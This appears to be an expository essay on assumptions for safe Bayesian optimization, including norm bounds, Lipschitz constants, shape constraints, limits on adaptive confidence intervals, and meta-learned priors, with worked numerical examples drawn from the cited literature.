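An engineer may know more about a function's shape than how steep it can be. *Learning Functions and Uncertainty Sets Using Geometrically Constrained Kernel Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2022) proposed a way to combine such knowledge with a kernel model without assuming a norm bound. Fiedler's doctoral thesis, *Contributions to Kernel Methods in Systems and Control* (2025), develops the method in detail. The method covers constraints that can be written as inequalities on the function and its derivatives. *Kernel Machines with Shape Constraints* (Szabó, 2022), which presents joint work with Pierre-Cyril Aubin-Frankowski on the underlying technique, lists non-negative, increasing and convex functions among its examples.

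The method looks for a prediction g that solves

minimize Σ (g(xᵢ) - yᵢ)² + λ‖g‖²

subject to |g(xᵢ) - yᵢ| ≤ E for every reading, and the shape constraints at every input.

The last condition is the difficult one because it involves infinitely many inputs. Checking it at a finite set of points is easy, but g could violate it in between. The method therefore makes the condition stricter at those points. To ensure that g is non-negative everywhere, for instance, it requires

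g(zⱼ) ≥ η‖g‖ at every checkpoint zⱼ,

where η is the largest kernel distance d(x, zⱼ) between any input x and its nearest checkpoint. Between checkpoints, g can fall by at most ‖g‖·d(x, zⱼ), so it never drops below zero. Constraints on derivatives work in the same way if the kernel is smooth enough. (The thesis prints the norm of the constrained derivative in place of ‖g‖, but the argument needs ‖g‖.) The result is a finite convex program that standard solvers can handle.

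An RKHS norm also appears here, but it is the norm of the prediction g, which the solver computes, so the user does not need to know the norm of the true function.

The stricter condition may need many checkpoints. With the exponential kernel and checkpoints 0.25 apart, η is 0.48, so a prediction of norm 1.5 must be at least 0.73 at every checkpoint to guarantee that it is non-negative. With a spacing of 0.001, this minimum falls to about 0.05. Smoother kernels need far fewer checkpoints.

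The prediction g satisfies all the shape constraints and agrees with every reading to within E, so it lies inside any valid uncertainty band derived from the same assumptions. The safety guarantee still comes from the band, not from g. With only a Lipschitz constant, the tightest band consists of straight pieces with kinks, which can cause trouble for gradient-based controllers. Fiedler therefore also aims for smooth bands that are slightly wider but still valid.

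If L is the only shape constraint, this method can't certify more inputs than LoSBO, but other constraints can make a large difference. Suppose the engineer knows that the score in the running example never decreases between 0 and 1. A single reading of 0.25 at x = 0.25, with E = 0.01, then certifies every input from 0.25 to 1, whatever the value of L. Physical knowledge sometimes justifies such a claim, for instance that more heating never lowers a temperature. Assuming that the score never decreases would be wrong for |x| with the tent, which falls again after its peak. Fiedler and colleagues mention such constraints as a promising extension of safe Bayesian optimization, but leave them to future work.

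## Can a method adapt to an unknown norm and keep its guarantee?

A norm bound, a Lipschitz constant and a Gaussian process prior all restrict the function f before the first experiment. Researchers who estimate the norm hope that data can supply most of this restriction instead. Wenzel and colleagues write that their method requires "only reasonable prior knowledge about the target function" and removes a major obstacle to using kernel methods in control. Fiedler and colleagues consider it clear that the user must restrict f somehow to make any progress. Fiedler is an author of both papers, so the two views don't come from rival groups. How weak the restriction can be is still an open question.

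Samples can't bound the RKHS norm from above, but a method might not need an upper bound if its intervals could adapt to the readings. The intervals would have to be narrow when the readings look smooth, widen when they look rough, and contain f with the promised probability in both cases. In general, such intervals don't exist, and each exception requires a further assumption about f.

### Two functions with the same data

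Subtracting the tent from |x| doesn't change its values at the nine sample points, so noisy readings there have the same distribution for both functions. But at x = 0.625, the subtraction lowers the value from 0.625 to 0.125, which is unsafe.

Suppose a method is guaranteed, for each of these functions, to certify an unsafe input with probability at most 1%. If the second function is the true one, 0.625 is unsafe, so the method can certify it at most 1% of the time. The readings have the same distribution when |x| is the true function, so the method also certifies 0.625 at most 1% of the time in that case, even though the input is safe. Computing B from the readings doesn't help, because the computed B has the same distribution in both cases.

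Intervals have the same problem. If an interval must contain the true value 99% of the time for each function, it must contain both 0.125 and 0.625 at least 98% of the time. In those cases, it is at least 0.5 wide, even when |x| is the true function.

Now let the method promise 99% coverage for every function with a norm of up to 5. Halfway between two samples, the functions that share these nine values and respect the bound spread over a range of 3.36. The interval must therefore be at least that wide 98% of the time, while a user who knew the norm of |x| and had exact readings would need a width of only 0.03. If the promise covers every function in the RKHS, the range has no limit, and no interval at an unsampled input can keep the promise with a finite expected width. (Sampling that input would help, but a safe algorithm needs the certificate first.)

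### How much an interval can adapt

*An adaptation theory for nonparametric confidence intervals* (Cai and Low, 2004) covers the case in which two functions differ at the samples by an amount that noise could hide, which is more common than exact agreement at every sample.

Their proof starts with one normally distributed measurement of a quantity that has only two possible values, θ₀ and θ₁, lying d standard deviations apart. An interval has to contain the true value with probability 1 - α. Only three intervals are worth considering: θ₀ alone, θ₁ alone, or everything from θ₀ to θ₁. Suppose θ₀ is true. The method may report θ₁ alone with probability at most α. It also can't report θ₀ alone very often, since it would then do so too often when θ₁ is true. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the standard result on the best test between two hypotheses, the probability of reporting θ₀ alone is at most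 Φ(d - z_α), where Φ is the normal distribution function and z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. The method must therefore report the full interval with probability at least

1 - α - Φ(d - z_α).

For α = 0.01, this is 90% if the two values are one standard deviation apart, 62% if they are two apart, and 24% if they are three apart. So a narrow interval is possible only when the data separate the two possibilities quite clearly.

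To extend this to functions, Cai and Low consider a class F and a smaller class F₁ of smoother functions inside it. The interval for f(x) must have the stated coverage for every function in F, and they ask how short it can be when f happens to lie in F₁. Let ω be the largest difference at x between a function in F₁ and one in F whose noise-free data differ by at most z_α standard deviations in total. The worst expected length over F₁ is then at least

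(½ - α)·ω.

The second function only has to belong to F, so the class for which the user wants coverage determines the interval's length, even if the true function is much smoother. For convex, nested classes, such as RKHS balls with increasing B, Cai and Low also construct intervals that reach this lower bound up to a constant factor, so the bound fairly describes how much adaptation is possible.

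They credit Low (1997) with earlier examples in which not knowing the class makes the interval much longer. In their own example, the functions satisfy |f(x) - f(x')| ≤ M·|x - x'|^β, and the user doesn't know whether β is 1 or ½. With β = 1, M is a Lipschitz constant; a norm bound under the exponential kernel gives β = ½. If β is known to be 1, the best interval's length shrinks like n^(-1/3) with n readings. If the interval must also cover functions with β = ½, its length shrinks only like n^(-1/4), even when the true function has β = 1. For a million readings, these factors are 0.01 and 0.032.

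A user who doesn't know the constant must also allow for larger errors. A tent of height a with slopes ±M has a squared integral of 2a³/(3M), and noise can hide the tent if this integral is small enough. The greatest height that noise can hide is therefore proportional to M^(1/3), so a user who has to allow for slopes eight times as steep must allow for tents twice as high. Dense readings make this increase smaller than it was with nine samples, but they don't eliminate it. Without a limit on M, the hidden tent can be arbitrarily high.

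Armstrong and Kolesár reach a similar conclusion for regression in *Optimal Inference in a Class of Regression Models* (2018). They show that if a class of functions is convex and contains -f whenever it contains f, intervals whose width the user fixes in advance are close to the best possible, even when the true function is very smooth. Choosing the smoothness bound from the data therefore can't make the intervals much tighter without losing coverage for some functions in the class. An RKHS ball has both properties, so a user who insists on coverage up to B = 5 can't tighten the intervals much when the data suggest a norm of 1.5. Economists who use these intervals have to choose the bound themselves, and can report how the result changes with it, as in the earlier calculation that a certificate at 0.875 holds up to B = 2.43.

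The second condition in that theorem also suggests where adaptation may work. The increasing functions form a convex class, but the negative of an increasing function is decreasing and so falls outside it. If the user knows that f increases between 0 and 1, the exact readings f(0.5) = 0.5 and f(0.75) = 0.75 confine f(0.625) to the interval from 0.5 to 0.75. If the readings were 0.5 and 0.51 instead, the interval would be only 0.01 wide. Its width adapts to the function without any B or L. Cai and Low cite confidence bands by Hengartner and Stark and by Dümbgen that adapt in this way. But finitely many readings can disprove that a function is increasing and cannot prove it, so the user has to know this too.

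### Self-similar functions

Statisticians have also looked for assumptions that restore adaptation without fixing the function's shape or size. In *Confidence Bands in Density Estimation* (2010), Giné and Nickl use a condition now known as self-similarity. Let f_j be an approximation of f that leaves out details finer than 2^(-j). The condition requires that

c·2^(-jβ) ≤ max |f - f_j| ≤ C·2^(-jβ) for every j from some j₀ onwards.

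The right-hand inequality is an ordinary smoothness assumption. The left-hand one is unusual because it requires a minimum amount of roughness at every scale. Together they imply that the error at one scale is at most (C/c)·2^(-β) times the error at the previous scale, so a function that looks smooth at coarse scales can't be rough at fine ones. A user can then estimate β from the coarse scales.

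A similar condition would make the extrapolation of norms rigorous. Suppose the user knows that each halving of the sample spacing adds at most half as much to the interpolant's squared norm as the previous halving did. For |x|, going from five samples to nine added 0.0047 to the squared norm. All further halvings can add at most 0.0047·(½ + ¼ + …) = 0.0047 in total, so the norm is at most 1.5285, compared with a true value of 1.5275.

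Adding the tent to |x| violates the condition. The next grid includes the point 0.625 and adds about 2.05 to the squared norm, more than 400 times the previous increase. That would expose the violation, but a narrower tent would not show up until a later grid. The condition also applies to every grid finer than those the user has tried.

Giné and Nickl show that functions violating self-similarity are topologically rare, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change can turn any of them into a self-similar function. But a user with a finite number of samples still needs values for the self-similarity constants, and these are no easier to find than B. For example, the function with the tent added has the same β as |x| and differs only in its constants, so it may well be self-similar with a larger C/c or a later j₀.

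*On Adaptive Inference and Confidence Bands* (Hoffmann and Nickl, 2011) shows that an adaptive band for two smoothness classes requires removing from the rougher class the functions that lie very close to the smoother class without belonging to it, and that removing them is enough. The remaining functions must be separated from the smoother class by about the error of estimating a function in the rougher class. The removed functions are essentially those that one can't distinguish from smooth ones using the data. The excluded zone shrinks as readings accumulate, so any fixed function eventually leaves it, but an engineer with 30 experiments can't tell whether the score function has left it yet.

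### Cones instead of balls

Numerical integration has a related problem, since an algorithm that samples a function has to decide when to stop. The usual guarantee assumes a bound σ on some measure of roughness, which confines f to a ball. Clancy, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *The Cost of Deterministic, Adaptive, Automatic Algorithms*, point out that such an algorithm may work for f and fail for a multiple of f, because the multiple lies outside the ball. They use a cone instead, a set that contains every multiple of each of its members. For recovering a function on [0, 1] from exact samples, the condition is

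max |f''| ≤ τ · max |f' - (f(1) - f(0))|.

The right-hand side measures how far the slope departs from its average, and τ limits how sharply f can bend relative to that departure. For example, x² and 1000x² both satisfy the condition for any τ of at least 2.

The cone makes an upper bound possible because samples can estimate the right-hand side. Let W be the maximum there, and W_n the same quantity for the straight lines between n equally spaced samples. Clancy and colleagues prove that W exceeds W_n by at most max |f''|/(2n - 2). Inserting this into the cone condition and solving for max |f''| gives

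max |f''| ≤ τ·W_n / (1 - τ/(2n - 2)), provided that n > 1 + τ/2.

With nine samples of x² and τ = 8, W_n is 0.875 and the bound is 14, while the true value is 2. The bound is loose but rigorous, so it guarantees that the straight lines are within 0.027 of the function.

The same idea works for the RKHS norm. Assume that ‖f‖ ≤ τ·max |f|. The maximum of |f| is at most the maximum of the interpolant plus the noise-free error bound, so for the nine samples of |x|

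‖f‖ ≤ τ·(1 + 0.353·√(‖f‖² - 2.3316)).

With τ = 1.6, the inequality implies a norm of at most 3.2, and with τ = 2, a norm of at most 6.3. If τ is 2.84 or more, it gives no upper bound. The user gets a valid B from the samples but has to supply τ. If the tent is a tenth as wide as before, its function has a norm of 5.23 and a maximum of 1.125, so a cone that includes it needs a τ of about 4.6, which is too large to give a bound with nine samples.

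The algorithms of Clancy and colleagues can detect from the samples that τ is too small. They compute a lower bound on the roughness of f and, if it is too large for the assumed cone, increase τ and continue. Clancy and colleagues tested the integration algorithm on 10,000 random bump-shaped functions of very different widths. With a starting value of τ = 1000, it integrated 68% correctly without a warning and another 20% correctly with a warning that it had reached its sampling limit. It got the remaining 12% wrong without a warning. With a starting value of 10, it got 75% wrong without a warning. Three widely used MATLAB routines failed on between 71% and 92%.

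The algorithm correctly integrated every test function that ended up in the cone and triggered no warning, as the theorem guarantees. But when a bump falls entirely between samples, all readings are zero, so the algorithm does not increase τ. Clancy and colleagues interpret 1/τ as the length scale of the spikes the user wants to catch, which at least gives the user a concrete quantity to choose.

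### Letting the norm bound grow

Another idea is to start with a guess for B and keep raising it. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, do this for ordinary Bayesian optimization, where a bad experiment costs performance but does no damage. They start with a length-scale θ₀ and a norm bound B₀, and at step t use

θ_t = θ₀/g(t) and B_t = b(t)·g(t)^d·B₀,

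where b and g are increasing functions and d is the number of inputs. Raising b(t) allows larger norms. Raising g(t) shortens the length-scale, which admits rougher functions. The factor g(t)^d makes up for the increase in norm that a shorter length-scale can cause, though by the lemma they use g(t)^(d/2) would be enough.

The algorithm tests the input with the highest upper end of the band. Its regret R_t is the total shortfall of the first t experiments compared with the best input. With probability at least 1 - δ,

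R_t ≤ 2B · max{g⁻¹(θ₀/θ), b⁻¹(B/B₀)} + √(C₁ · t · β_t · I_t).

Here θ and B are the correct length-scale and norm bound, and g⁻¹ and b⁻¹ give the number of steps until g and b have grown enough. With several inputs, θ₀/θ is the largest ratio across the inputs. The constant C₁ depends on the noise, √β_t is the multiplier of the band computed with B_t, and I_t measures how much information the readings carry. The first term covers the steps when the assumed class is still too small, and the second covers the remaining steps. If b and g grow without limit but slowly enough, for instance like log t, then R_t/t goes to zero for common kernels, so the algorithm eventually finds the optimum without knowing θ or B.

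This is a form of adaptation, but its guarantee covers the average over a long run. Berkenkamp and colleagues state that the band need not contain f during the first phase. If the length-scale is correct, b(t) = log t, and B₀ is five times too small, the band becomes valid after e⁵ ≈ 148 experiments. If B₀ is ten times too small, it takes about 22,000. The effect of any finite number of bad experiments on R_t/t vanishes as t grows, but a safety guarantee has to account for each one.

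An unsafe test can happen very early. In the example with only two samples of |x|, assuming B = 1.4 was enough to certify the unsafe input x = 0. A rule that raises B to 1.6 at the next step is correct from then on, but it has already tested x = 0.

Increasing the norm bound B faster doesn't solve the problem either. The wider confidence band helps ordinary Bayesian optimization because it raises the upper bounds and sends the algorithm to new places, where samples can reveal its mistakes. But it also lowers the lower bounds, which shrinks the set of inputs that SafeOpt can certify as safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that if neither B nor the length-scale is known, the only way to avoid missing a local bump is to keep exploring until the samples cover the whole domain. A safe algorithm can't do that because it may not sample the unsafe part.

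Fitting the length-scale to the readings doesn't help, as Lederer and colleagues' test with a flat upper half suggested. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe a function that is almost linear except for a sharp bump at its maximum. Most of the posterior probability went to length-scales much longer than the correct one, and the band missed the bump.

### The price of not knowing the kernel

Liu and Singh (2023), in *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits*, ask how much regret an algorithm must accept if it doesn't know how smooth the kernel should be. In a bandit problem, each experiment both earns a reward and provides information. They consider Matérn kernels with one input, where a parameter ν sets the smoothness (ν = ½ gives the exponential kernel). If ν is known, the best possible regret after T experiments grows like T^((ν+1)/(2ν+1)), apart from logarithmic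 factors.

They prove that no algorithm can reach this rate for two different values of ν at once. An algorithm that is optimal for the smoother kernel, with parameter ν₂, has a regret on some function of the rougher kernel, with parameter ν₁, of at least about

T^((ν₁ν₂ + 2ν₂ + 1)/((ν₁ + 1)(2ν₂ + 1))).

The reason is again that two different functions can look alike. To keep its regret small on smooth functions, an algorithm must run few experiments away from the apparent maximum, so it collects too little data there to detect a higher but narrower peak.

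Adapting increases regret moderately. For ν₁ = ½ and ν₂ = 3/2, the exponent rises from 0.75 to 0.79, which makes regret 1.8 times as large after a million experiments, leaving constants aside. A method called CORRAL, which runs several algorithms with different assumptions and learns which one to rely on, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Its regret per experiment still goes to zero whichever kernel on its list is correct. However, the theorem for CORRAL assumes that the correct pair of ν and B is on the list, so the user must still supply a largest norm.

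Liu and Singh regard an unknown norm as the lesser problem, because it multiplies the regret but leaves the exponent unchanged. That ranking doesn't carry over to safety certificates, because the two-function argument works even when the kernel is perfectly known and only the norm is unknown. Their results also don't establish coverage, because an algorithm can have low regret while its confidence bands are wrong.

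### The condition behind each estimator

The norm estimators described earlier can now be compared by what they require of the unknown function.

| Method | Condition it relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety factor on the interpolant's norm (Scharnhorst and colleagues) | a cone: ‖f‖ is at most the factor times ‖s‖ | a feature between samples needs a larger factor |
| Extrapolation from dense grids (Tokmak and colleagues; Wenzel and colleagues) | a kind of self-similarity: the norm keeps growing as it did on the first grids | a feature appears only on a finer grid |
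| Norms of random functions (PACSBO and its successor) | the norm of f behaves like one more draw from the user's distribution | the machine is unlike the random functions |
| Growing bound (Berkenkamp and colleagues) | B_t exceeds the norm at some point | early experiments rely on a bound that is too low |

For extrapolation, the theorem on convergence rates bounds the missing part of the norm from above, but it doesn't guarantee that the coarse grids already show a representative share of the roughness, which self-similarity also requires.

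The random-function estimator uses neither a cone nor self-similarity, so it depends on the units of the score. Suppose an engineer records ten times |x| instead of |x| and leaves the random coefficients between -1 and 1. The norm of the interpolant through the nine samples becomes ten times as large, but the random part adds the same amount to the squared norm as before. The estimate drops from about three times the true norm to 4% above it. Rescaling the coefficients with the score avoids this. The shared-distribution assumption would still guarantee coverage only on average over many functions, so the estimator doesn't contradict the impossibility results, which concern coverage for each function separately.

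There is no reason to expect a better estimator to overturn those results, because the two-function argument applies to anything computed from the readings. Evidence about the functions themselves could change the practical outlook. A proof that the score functions of some recognizable kind of machine lie in a cone with a known τ would make a data-driven norm bound rigorous for those machines. Measurements on many similar machines could make such a τ plausible, but they wouldn't prove it for the next one. A weaker definition of safety would also help. If a few slight violations were tolerable and the user could limit their severity, the goal would be to keep the loss from early mistakes small, and the regret results show that algorithms can adapt under that goal.

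## Which assumption can a user justify?

Some restriction on the unknown function f has to remain, and the other disagreement is about which one an engineer can justify for a real machine. Fiedler and colleagues keep the Lipschitz constant L and drop the norm bound B, while Tokmak and colleagues do the reverse. Part of this dispute is a matter of logic, because if one assumption implies another, the implied one can't be harder to justify.

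### From a norm bound to a slope

A norm bound always limits how fast f can change, but it does so in the kernel distance introduced together with the norm, here written d_k:

|f(x) - f(x')| ≤ B · d_k(x, x').

For any two inputs, some function of norm B reaches this limit. All functions with norm at most B therefore share an ordinary Lipschitz constant exactly when some number C satisfies d_k(x, x') ≤ C·|x - x'| for all x and x'. In that case, B·C is such a constant.

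The squared-exponential kernel exp(-|x - x'|²/(2ℓ²)) meets this condition with C = 1/ℓ for any number of inputs. A user who can justify B for this kernel can also justify L = B/ℓ, so L is the weaker assumption. For the Matérn kernel in one example from Tokmak and colleagues, C is √3/ℓ. With their length-scale of 0.1 and norm of 5, the slope can be as high as 87 on a domain of width 1. If the lower end of the band at a tested input is 1 above the safety threshold, their rule certifies a radius of only about 0.012 around that input.

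The exponential kernel fails the condition. For two inputs a small distance r apart, d_k is about √(2r), so a bound equal to the norm of |x| allows a function to change by 0.0216 over a distance of 0.0001, an average slope of 216. The space contains steep functions with small norms, such as a tent 0.01 high with a half-width of 0.0001, which has a slope of 100 and a norm of 1.

Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, proves a general version of this square-root rule. If the kernel has Lipschitz constant L_k in each argument, then

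|f(x) - f(x')| ≤ √(2L_k) · ‖f‖ · √|x - x'|.

A Lipschitz kernel doesn't guarantee Lipschitz functions. The exponential kernel, for example, has L_k = 1, but its RKHS contains functions that are not Lipschitz. A corollary in the paper also omits ‖f‖.

The paper also proposes a criterion for kernels that do guarantee Lipschitz bounds, which requires that k(x, x') can be written as a sum Σ fᵢ(x)fᵢ(x') in which all the fᵢ share one Lipschitz constant. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. For example, the functions fᵢ(x) = sin(ix)/i, for i = 1, 2, 3, ..., all have Lipschitz constant 1. On the interval from 0 to π, they give the kernel min(x, x')·(π - max(x, x'))/2, for which d_k² = (πr - r²)/2 with r = |x - x'|, so changes in function values are again limited only by a multiple of √r. The proof wrongly bounds a sum of absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares, but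 the inequality holds in the other direction. Checking d_k directly avoids the problem.

Fiedler does not establish how much the implied Lipschitz constant overstates a typical function's slope. For the squared-exponential kernel, a norm bound of 1 implies a Lipschitz constant of 1/ℓ. The function (x/ℓ)·exp(-x²/(2ℓ²)) has norm 1 and reaches this slope at zero. The kernel centred on zero also has norm 1, but its steepest slope is 0.61/ℓ.

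### From a slope to a norm bound

In the running example's space, one can go the other way. Suppose that on [-1, 1] the magnitude of f never exceeds M and its slope never exceeds L. The interval has length 2, so in the integral formula for the squared norm the f² term is at most M² and the f'² term at most L². The end points add at most M². Therefore

‖f‖² ≤ 2M² + L².

For |x|, both M and L are 1, which gives a norm bound of √3 ≈ 1.73, compared with the true 1.53. A user can calculate this B, without guessing, from two quantities that engineers often know. With the nine noisy samples from the first section, it widens SafeOpt's band slightly, from 0.79 to 0.86 on either side of the prediction.

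The formula overestimates the norm more when a function is steep in only one place, because it applies the steepest slope everywhere. For |x| with the tent added, M is 1.125 and L is 6, so the formula gives 6.2, while the true norm is 2.21.

A user who knows L may do better by using it directly. With nine exact readings and B = 1.73, the noise-free error bound halfway between samples is 0.29. With L = 1, the value there can differ from the average of the two neighbouring readings by at most 0.125. For |x| it can't differ at all, because the function rises or falls at the maximum rate between every two neighbouring samples. Converting L into B makes more sense when the noise has no hard limit, because a norm-based band can average out random errors.

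With smoother kernels, magnitude and slope are no longer enough. For the kernel (1 + r)·exp(-r), the Matérn 1 of Wenzel and colleagues' list, the squared norm on [-1, 1] is

¼ ∫ (f² + 2f'² + f''²) dx

plus terms for f and f' at the end points. If the second derivative never exceeds C in magnitude, the same argument gives

‖f‖² ≤ (3/2)M² + ML + 2L² + ½C².

For sin(2πx), this gives a bound of 29.4 against a true norm of 21.2, so the formula works well enough when C is known. But few engineers could say how sharply a score function bends at its sharpest point, and that number can outweigh everything else. Rounding off the corner of |x| with a parabola between -0.01 and 0.01 gives a function with a norm of 7.4. Rounding it between -0.001 and 0.001 instead raises the norm to 22, although the two functions differ by less than 0.005 everywhere and neither has a slope above 1.

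A norm bound is even harder to justify for the squared-exponential kernel, because its norm on the whole line adds up the squares of derivatives of every order. It also gets harder with more inputs. With three, even the exponential kernel's norm involves second derivatives, so limits on M and L no longer give any value for B.

The rounded corner is also relevant to a more basic assumption, that f lies in the RKHS at all. Tokmak and colleagues consider this assumption generally unrestrictive, because the RKHS of many kernels contains a function within any chosen ε of f. Fiedler and colleagues agree that such kernels are common, but say that requiring f itself to lie in the RKHS is much more stringent. They are right to make this distinction, because |x| lies outside the Matérn 1 space even though its rounded versions approximate it arbitrarily closely. The norms of those versions grow without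 limit as ε shrinks, so the approximation argument doesn't give a bound B. A user who relies on it would also have to account for ε in every certificate.

Neither a bound B on the RKHS norm nor a Lipschitz constant L is the weaker assumption for all kernels. With the squared-exponential kernel, B implies L. With the exponential kernel and a one-dimensional input, L and a known range together imply B. In most other cases with multidimensional inputs and smooth kernels, a user who can justify a Lipschitz constant cannot derive a norm bound from it.

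### Physical limits and simulators

Lipschitz bounds have a longer history in system identification, where engineers build models of a system from measurements. Fiedler and colleagues credit Milanese and Novara with introducing and popularizing them there in 2004, using known bounds on the slope and the noise to derive uncertainty intervals for regression. Fiedler's group also connects L to sensitivity analysis, the study of how strongly an output responds to each input.

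Such a bound can come from physics. Suppose x is the power of a heater in a tank and f(x) is the tank's final temperature. If the tank loses at least 0.5 kilowatts for every degree above its surroundings, the final temperature can rise by at most 2 degrees per kilowatt, so L = 2. A user can calculate this L without any temperature readings, and it also holds at settings nobody has tried, as long as the heat-loss figure does. An engineer could dispute that figure by pointing to better insulation, for instance, but would probably find it much harder to argue about whether an RKHS norm is 5 or 10.

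Physics can also supply an L that is correct but too large to be useful. In Tokmak and colleagues' example of a stability limit, the state follows x_{k+1} = a·x_k. If the state starts at 1 and the score depends on its distance from zero after 10,000 steps, the slope with respect to a is 10,000·a⁹⁹⁹⁹, which is 0.45 at a = 0.999 and about 27,000 at a = 1.0001. An L that holds over this whole range must be at least the larger number, so a score 0.5 above the threshold certifies a radius of only 0.00002. An L chosen from behaviour around 0.999 would allow steps large enough to cross the stability limit.

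A simulator can help a user bound the Lipschitz constant or RKHS norm of the real score, because an engineer can run it at dangerous settings, densely and without noise. The real score is f = f_sim + g, where g is the simulator's error. The Lipschitz constant of f is at most the sum of the constants of f_sim and g, and the same holds for the norms. Methods for dense, noise-free samples can handle f_sim, but the user still needs a bound on the constant or norm of g.

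Knowing that g is small doesn't bound its slope. The earlier ripple 0.1·sin(50x) is small everywhere, yet its slope reaches 5. But an engineer who can vouch that the simulator is accurate to within 0.1 at every setting needs neither L nor B, and would only lose information by converting that knowledge into a slope or a norm. Every setting with f_sim(x) - 0.1 ≥ h is safe, because the real score can be at most 0.1 lower than the simulated one.

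### Priors learned from earlier tasks

A company that has already tuned twenty similar machines has evidence that it couldn't get from one machine alone. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) use this kind of data to choose a Gaussian process prior. They assume that the functions behind the earlier data are representative of the new one, for example because all of them are independent draws from the same random process. The readings from each machine need not be independent, so the data can come from earlier safe searches.

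Their method, SaMBO, first chooses the length-scale and variance of a squared-exponential kernel. For each earlier task and every possible t, it fits the Gaussian process to the first t readings and predicts the rest. At 20 confidence levels between 80% and 100%, it checks whether the predicted intervals contain at least that share of the remaining readings. For the safety constraint, a kernel qualifies only if it passes all of these checks. SaMBO then looks for the qualifying kernel with the narrowest intervals on average.

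Trying every combination would take too long. Because a larger variance and a shorter length-scale widen the intervals, the search can discard all combinations with a smaller variance and a longer length-scale than one that fails. Rothfuss and colleagues note that, for the length-scale, the calibration score's adherence to this pattern is only an empirical rule, though it almost always holds. The user also has to supply a range that contains the best combination. Rothfuss and colleagues used length-scales from 0.01 to 5 and variances from 1 to 6.

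In a second stage, neural networks learn a more detailed prior mean and kernel from the same tasks. This can easily go wrong when there are few tasks. Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, describe the predictions of existing methods of this type as "often being grossly overconfident". SaMBO adopts their remedy and penalizes the learned prior for departing from the plain Gaussian process chosen in the first stage, so the learned prior stays close to the plain one where the earlier tasks provide little data. SaMBO then uses the learned prior to run either SafeOpt or GoOSE, a similar algorithm that expands the safe set only towards promising inputs.

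The tests covered two families of artificial functions, with 40 earlier tasks each. They also covered a high-precision linear axis used for inspecting computer chips, with 20 earlier tasks of 400 readings each. On the axis, the algorithms tuned three controller gains while limiting vibrations that could cause damage. Each task was a movement of a different length, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres. In simulation and on the real axis, SaMBO found good settings faster than SafeOpt and GoOSE did with the plain kernel from the first stage. No run violated a constraint.

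These results on real hardware are encouraging, and the learned prior is better grounded than one chosen by hand. But Rothfuss and colleagues report only "at least 4" unseen test tasks, with five runs on each. The five runs test the algorithm under different noise and starting points, but not on a different machine. If the method succeeds on all four tasks in an environment, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than 53% of such tasks.

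The calibration check also has gaps. Its highest level below 100% is about 98.9%, so after the first of 400 readings, four of the remaining 399 may fall outside that interval without disqualifying the kernel. (At 100% the interval is infinitely wide.) A new search depends most on its prior at this early stage. More importantly, the earlier data came from cautious runs of SafeOpt and contain only safe readings. That is realistic, but nobody checked the intervals in the unsafe region. Lederer and colleagues' function with the flat upper half showed how badly a kernel can mislead when all the readings come from the flat part of the domain.

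### Learning the kernel but keeping the norm

Kassraie, Rothfuss and Krause (2022), in *Meta-Learning Hypothesis Spaces for Sequential Decision-making*, use earlier tasks for a narrower purpose, which is to estimate the kernel. They assume that the correct kernel is a weighted sum of known base kernels, only a few of which have nonzero weights, and estimate the weights from the earlier data. They prove that, with enough of these data and under some technical conditions, the resulting confidence bands are valid and become as narrow as those for the correct kernel.

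This approach treats f as fixed, so it avoids the averaging over imagined machines that comes with a prior. But it still requires a known B and a list of base kernels that includes the right ones. The artificial tests used 20 base kernels, five of which mattered, and a B of 10. The earlier data came from 50 tasks with 50 readings each. A more realistic test tuned the settings of GLMNET, a program for fitting regression models, using 25 of 38 data sets to learn the kernel. A bad setting there only produces a poor regression model, so the test measures efficiency, not safety.

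Errors in the learned weights change the bound B that f requires. If f belongs only to the part of the space generated by one base kernel with weight η, its norm is proportional to 1/√η. A learned weight that is a quarter of the correct value doubles the norm, and a weight of zero puts f outside the learned space. The functions from earlier tasks must therefore together include every component that the new function needs. If the scores of twenty machines were all multiples of |x|, a method that keeps only the components found in those scores could drop the one needed for the tent.

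### When a new task resembles the old ones

For probabilities to carry over from the old tasks to a new one, the new task must be exchangeable with them, meaning that nothing about it marks it out in advance. Suppose a user knew the exact norms for 20 earlier machines and set B to the largest. If the new machine is exchangeable with those 20, its norm exceeds B with probability at most 1/21, or 4.8%. To get below 1%, the user would need at least 100 earlier machines. (This is also optimistic, because samples from the earlier machines give only lower bounds on their norms.)

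Exchangeability is a much more concrete claim about machines than about computer-generated functions. Twenty controllers from one production line, tested in random order, may well satisfy it. But people often retune a machine because its load has changed, it has worn or a part has been replaced, and then the new task is not exchangeable with the earlier ones. Rothfuss and colleagues acknowledge that safety may fail if the new task differs systematically from the earlier ones or if there is too little data.

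When the difference is measurable, the user can say more. On the linear axis, the length of the movement z distinguishes the tasks. A new movement of 1 millimetre lies between movements the engineers have already tried, whereas one of 100 millimetres does not. But even the claim that neighbouring movements behave alike is an assumption about a rate of change, such as

|f(x, z) - f(x, z')| ≤ L_z · |z - z'|.

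The old tasks can support or refute this claim, but they can't prove it, for the same reason that samples can't prove a bound on the slope in x. If the old data already show how the score behaves at dangerous settings, though, the engineer doesn't have to risk the new machine to find out.

### The assumptions side by side

The table compares what a user could offer to support each of the main assumptions. Anyone using readings to refute the norm bound or the noise bound has to allow for measurement error.

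| Assumption | Possible support | What could refute it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound B | limits on magnitude and slope, for the exponential kernel with one input; rarely anything for smoother kernels | an interpolant whose norm exceeds B | the band is too narrow between samples, often without warning |
| Regular decay rate, for extrapolating norms | dense, noise-free samples of a function that someone can compute, plus knowledge of its smoothness | a finer grid on which the norm grows faster than predicted | the estimated B is too low |
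| Shared distribution | many comparable machines, chosen in the same way as the new one | failures on more machines than the stated probability allows | the stated probability is wrong, and the bound may fail almost every time on some machines |
| Gaussian process prior | earlier tasks, or an engineer's considered judgement of probabilities | held-out readings that fall outside the intervals too often | the band can be far too narrow where there are no data |
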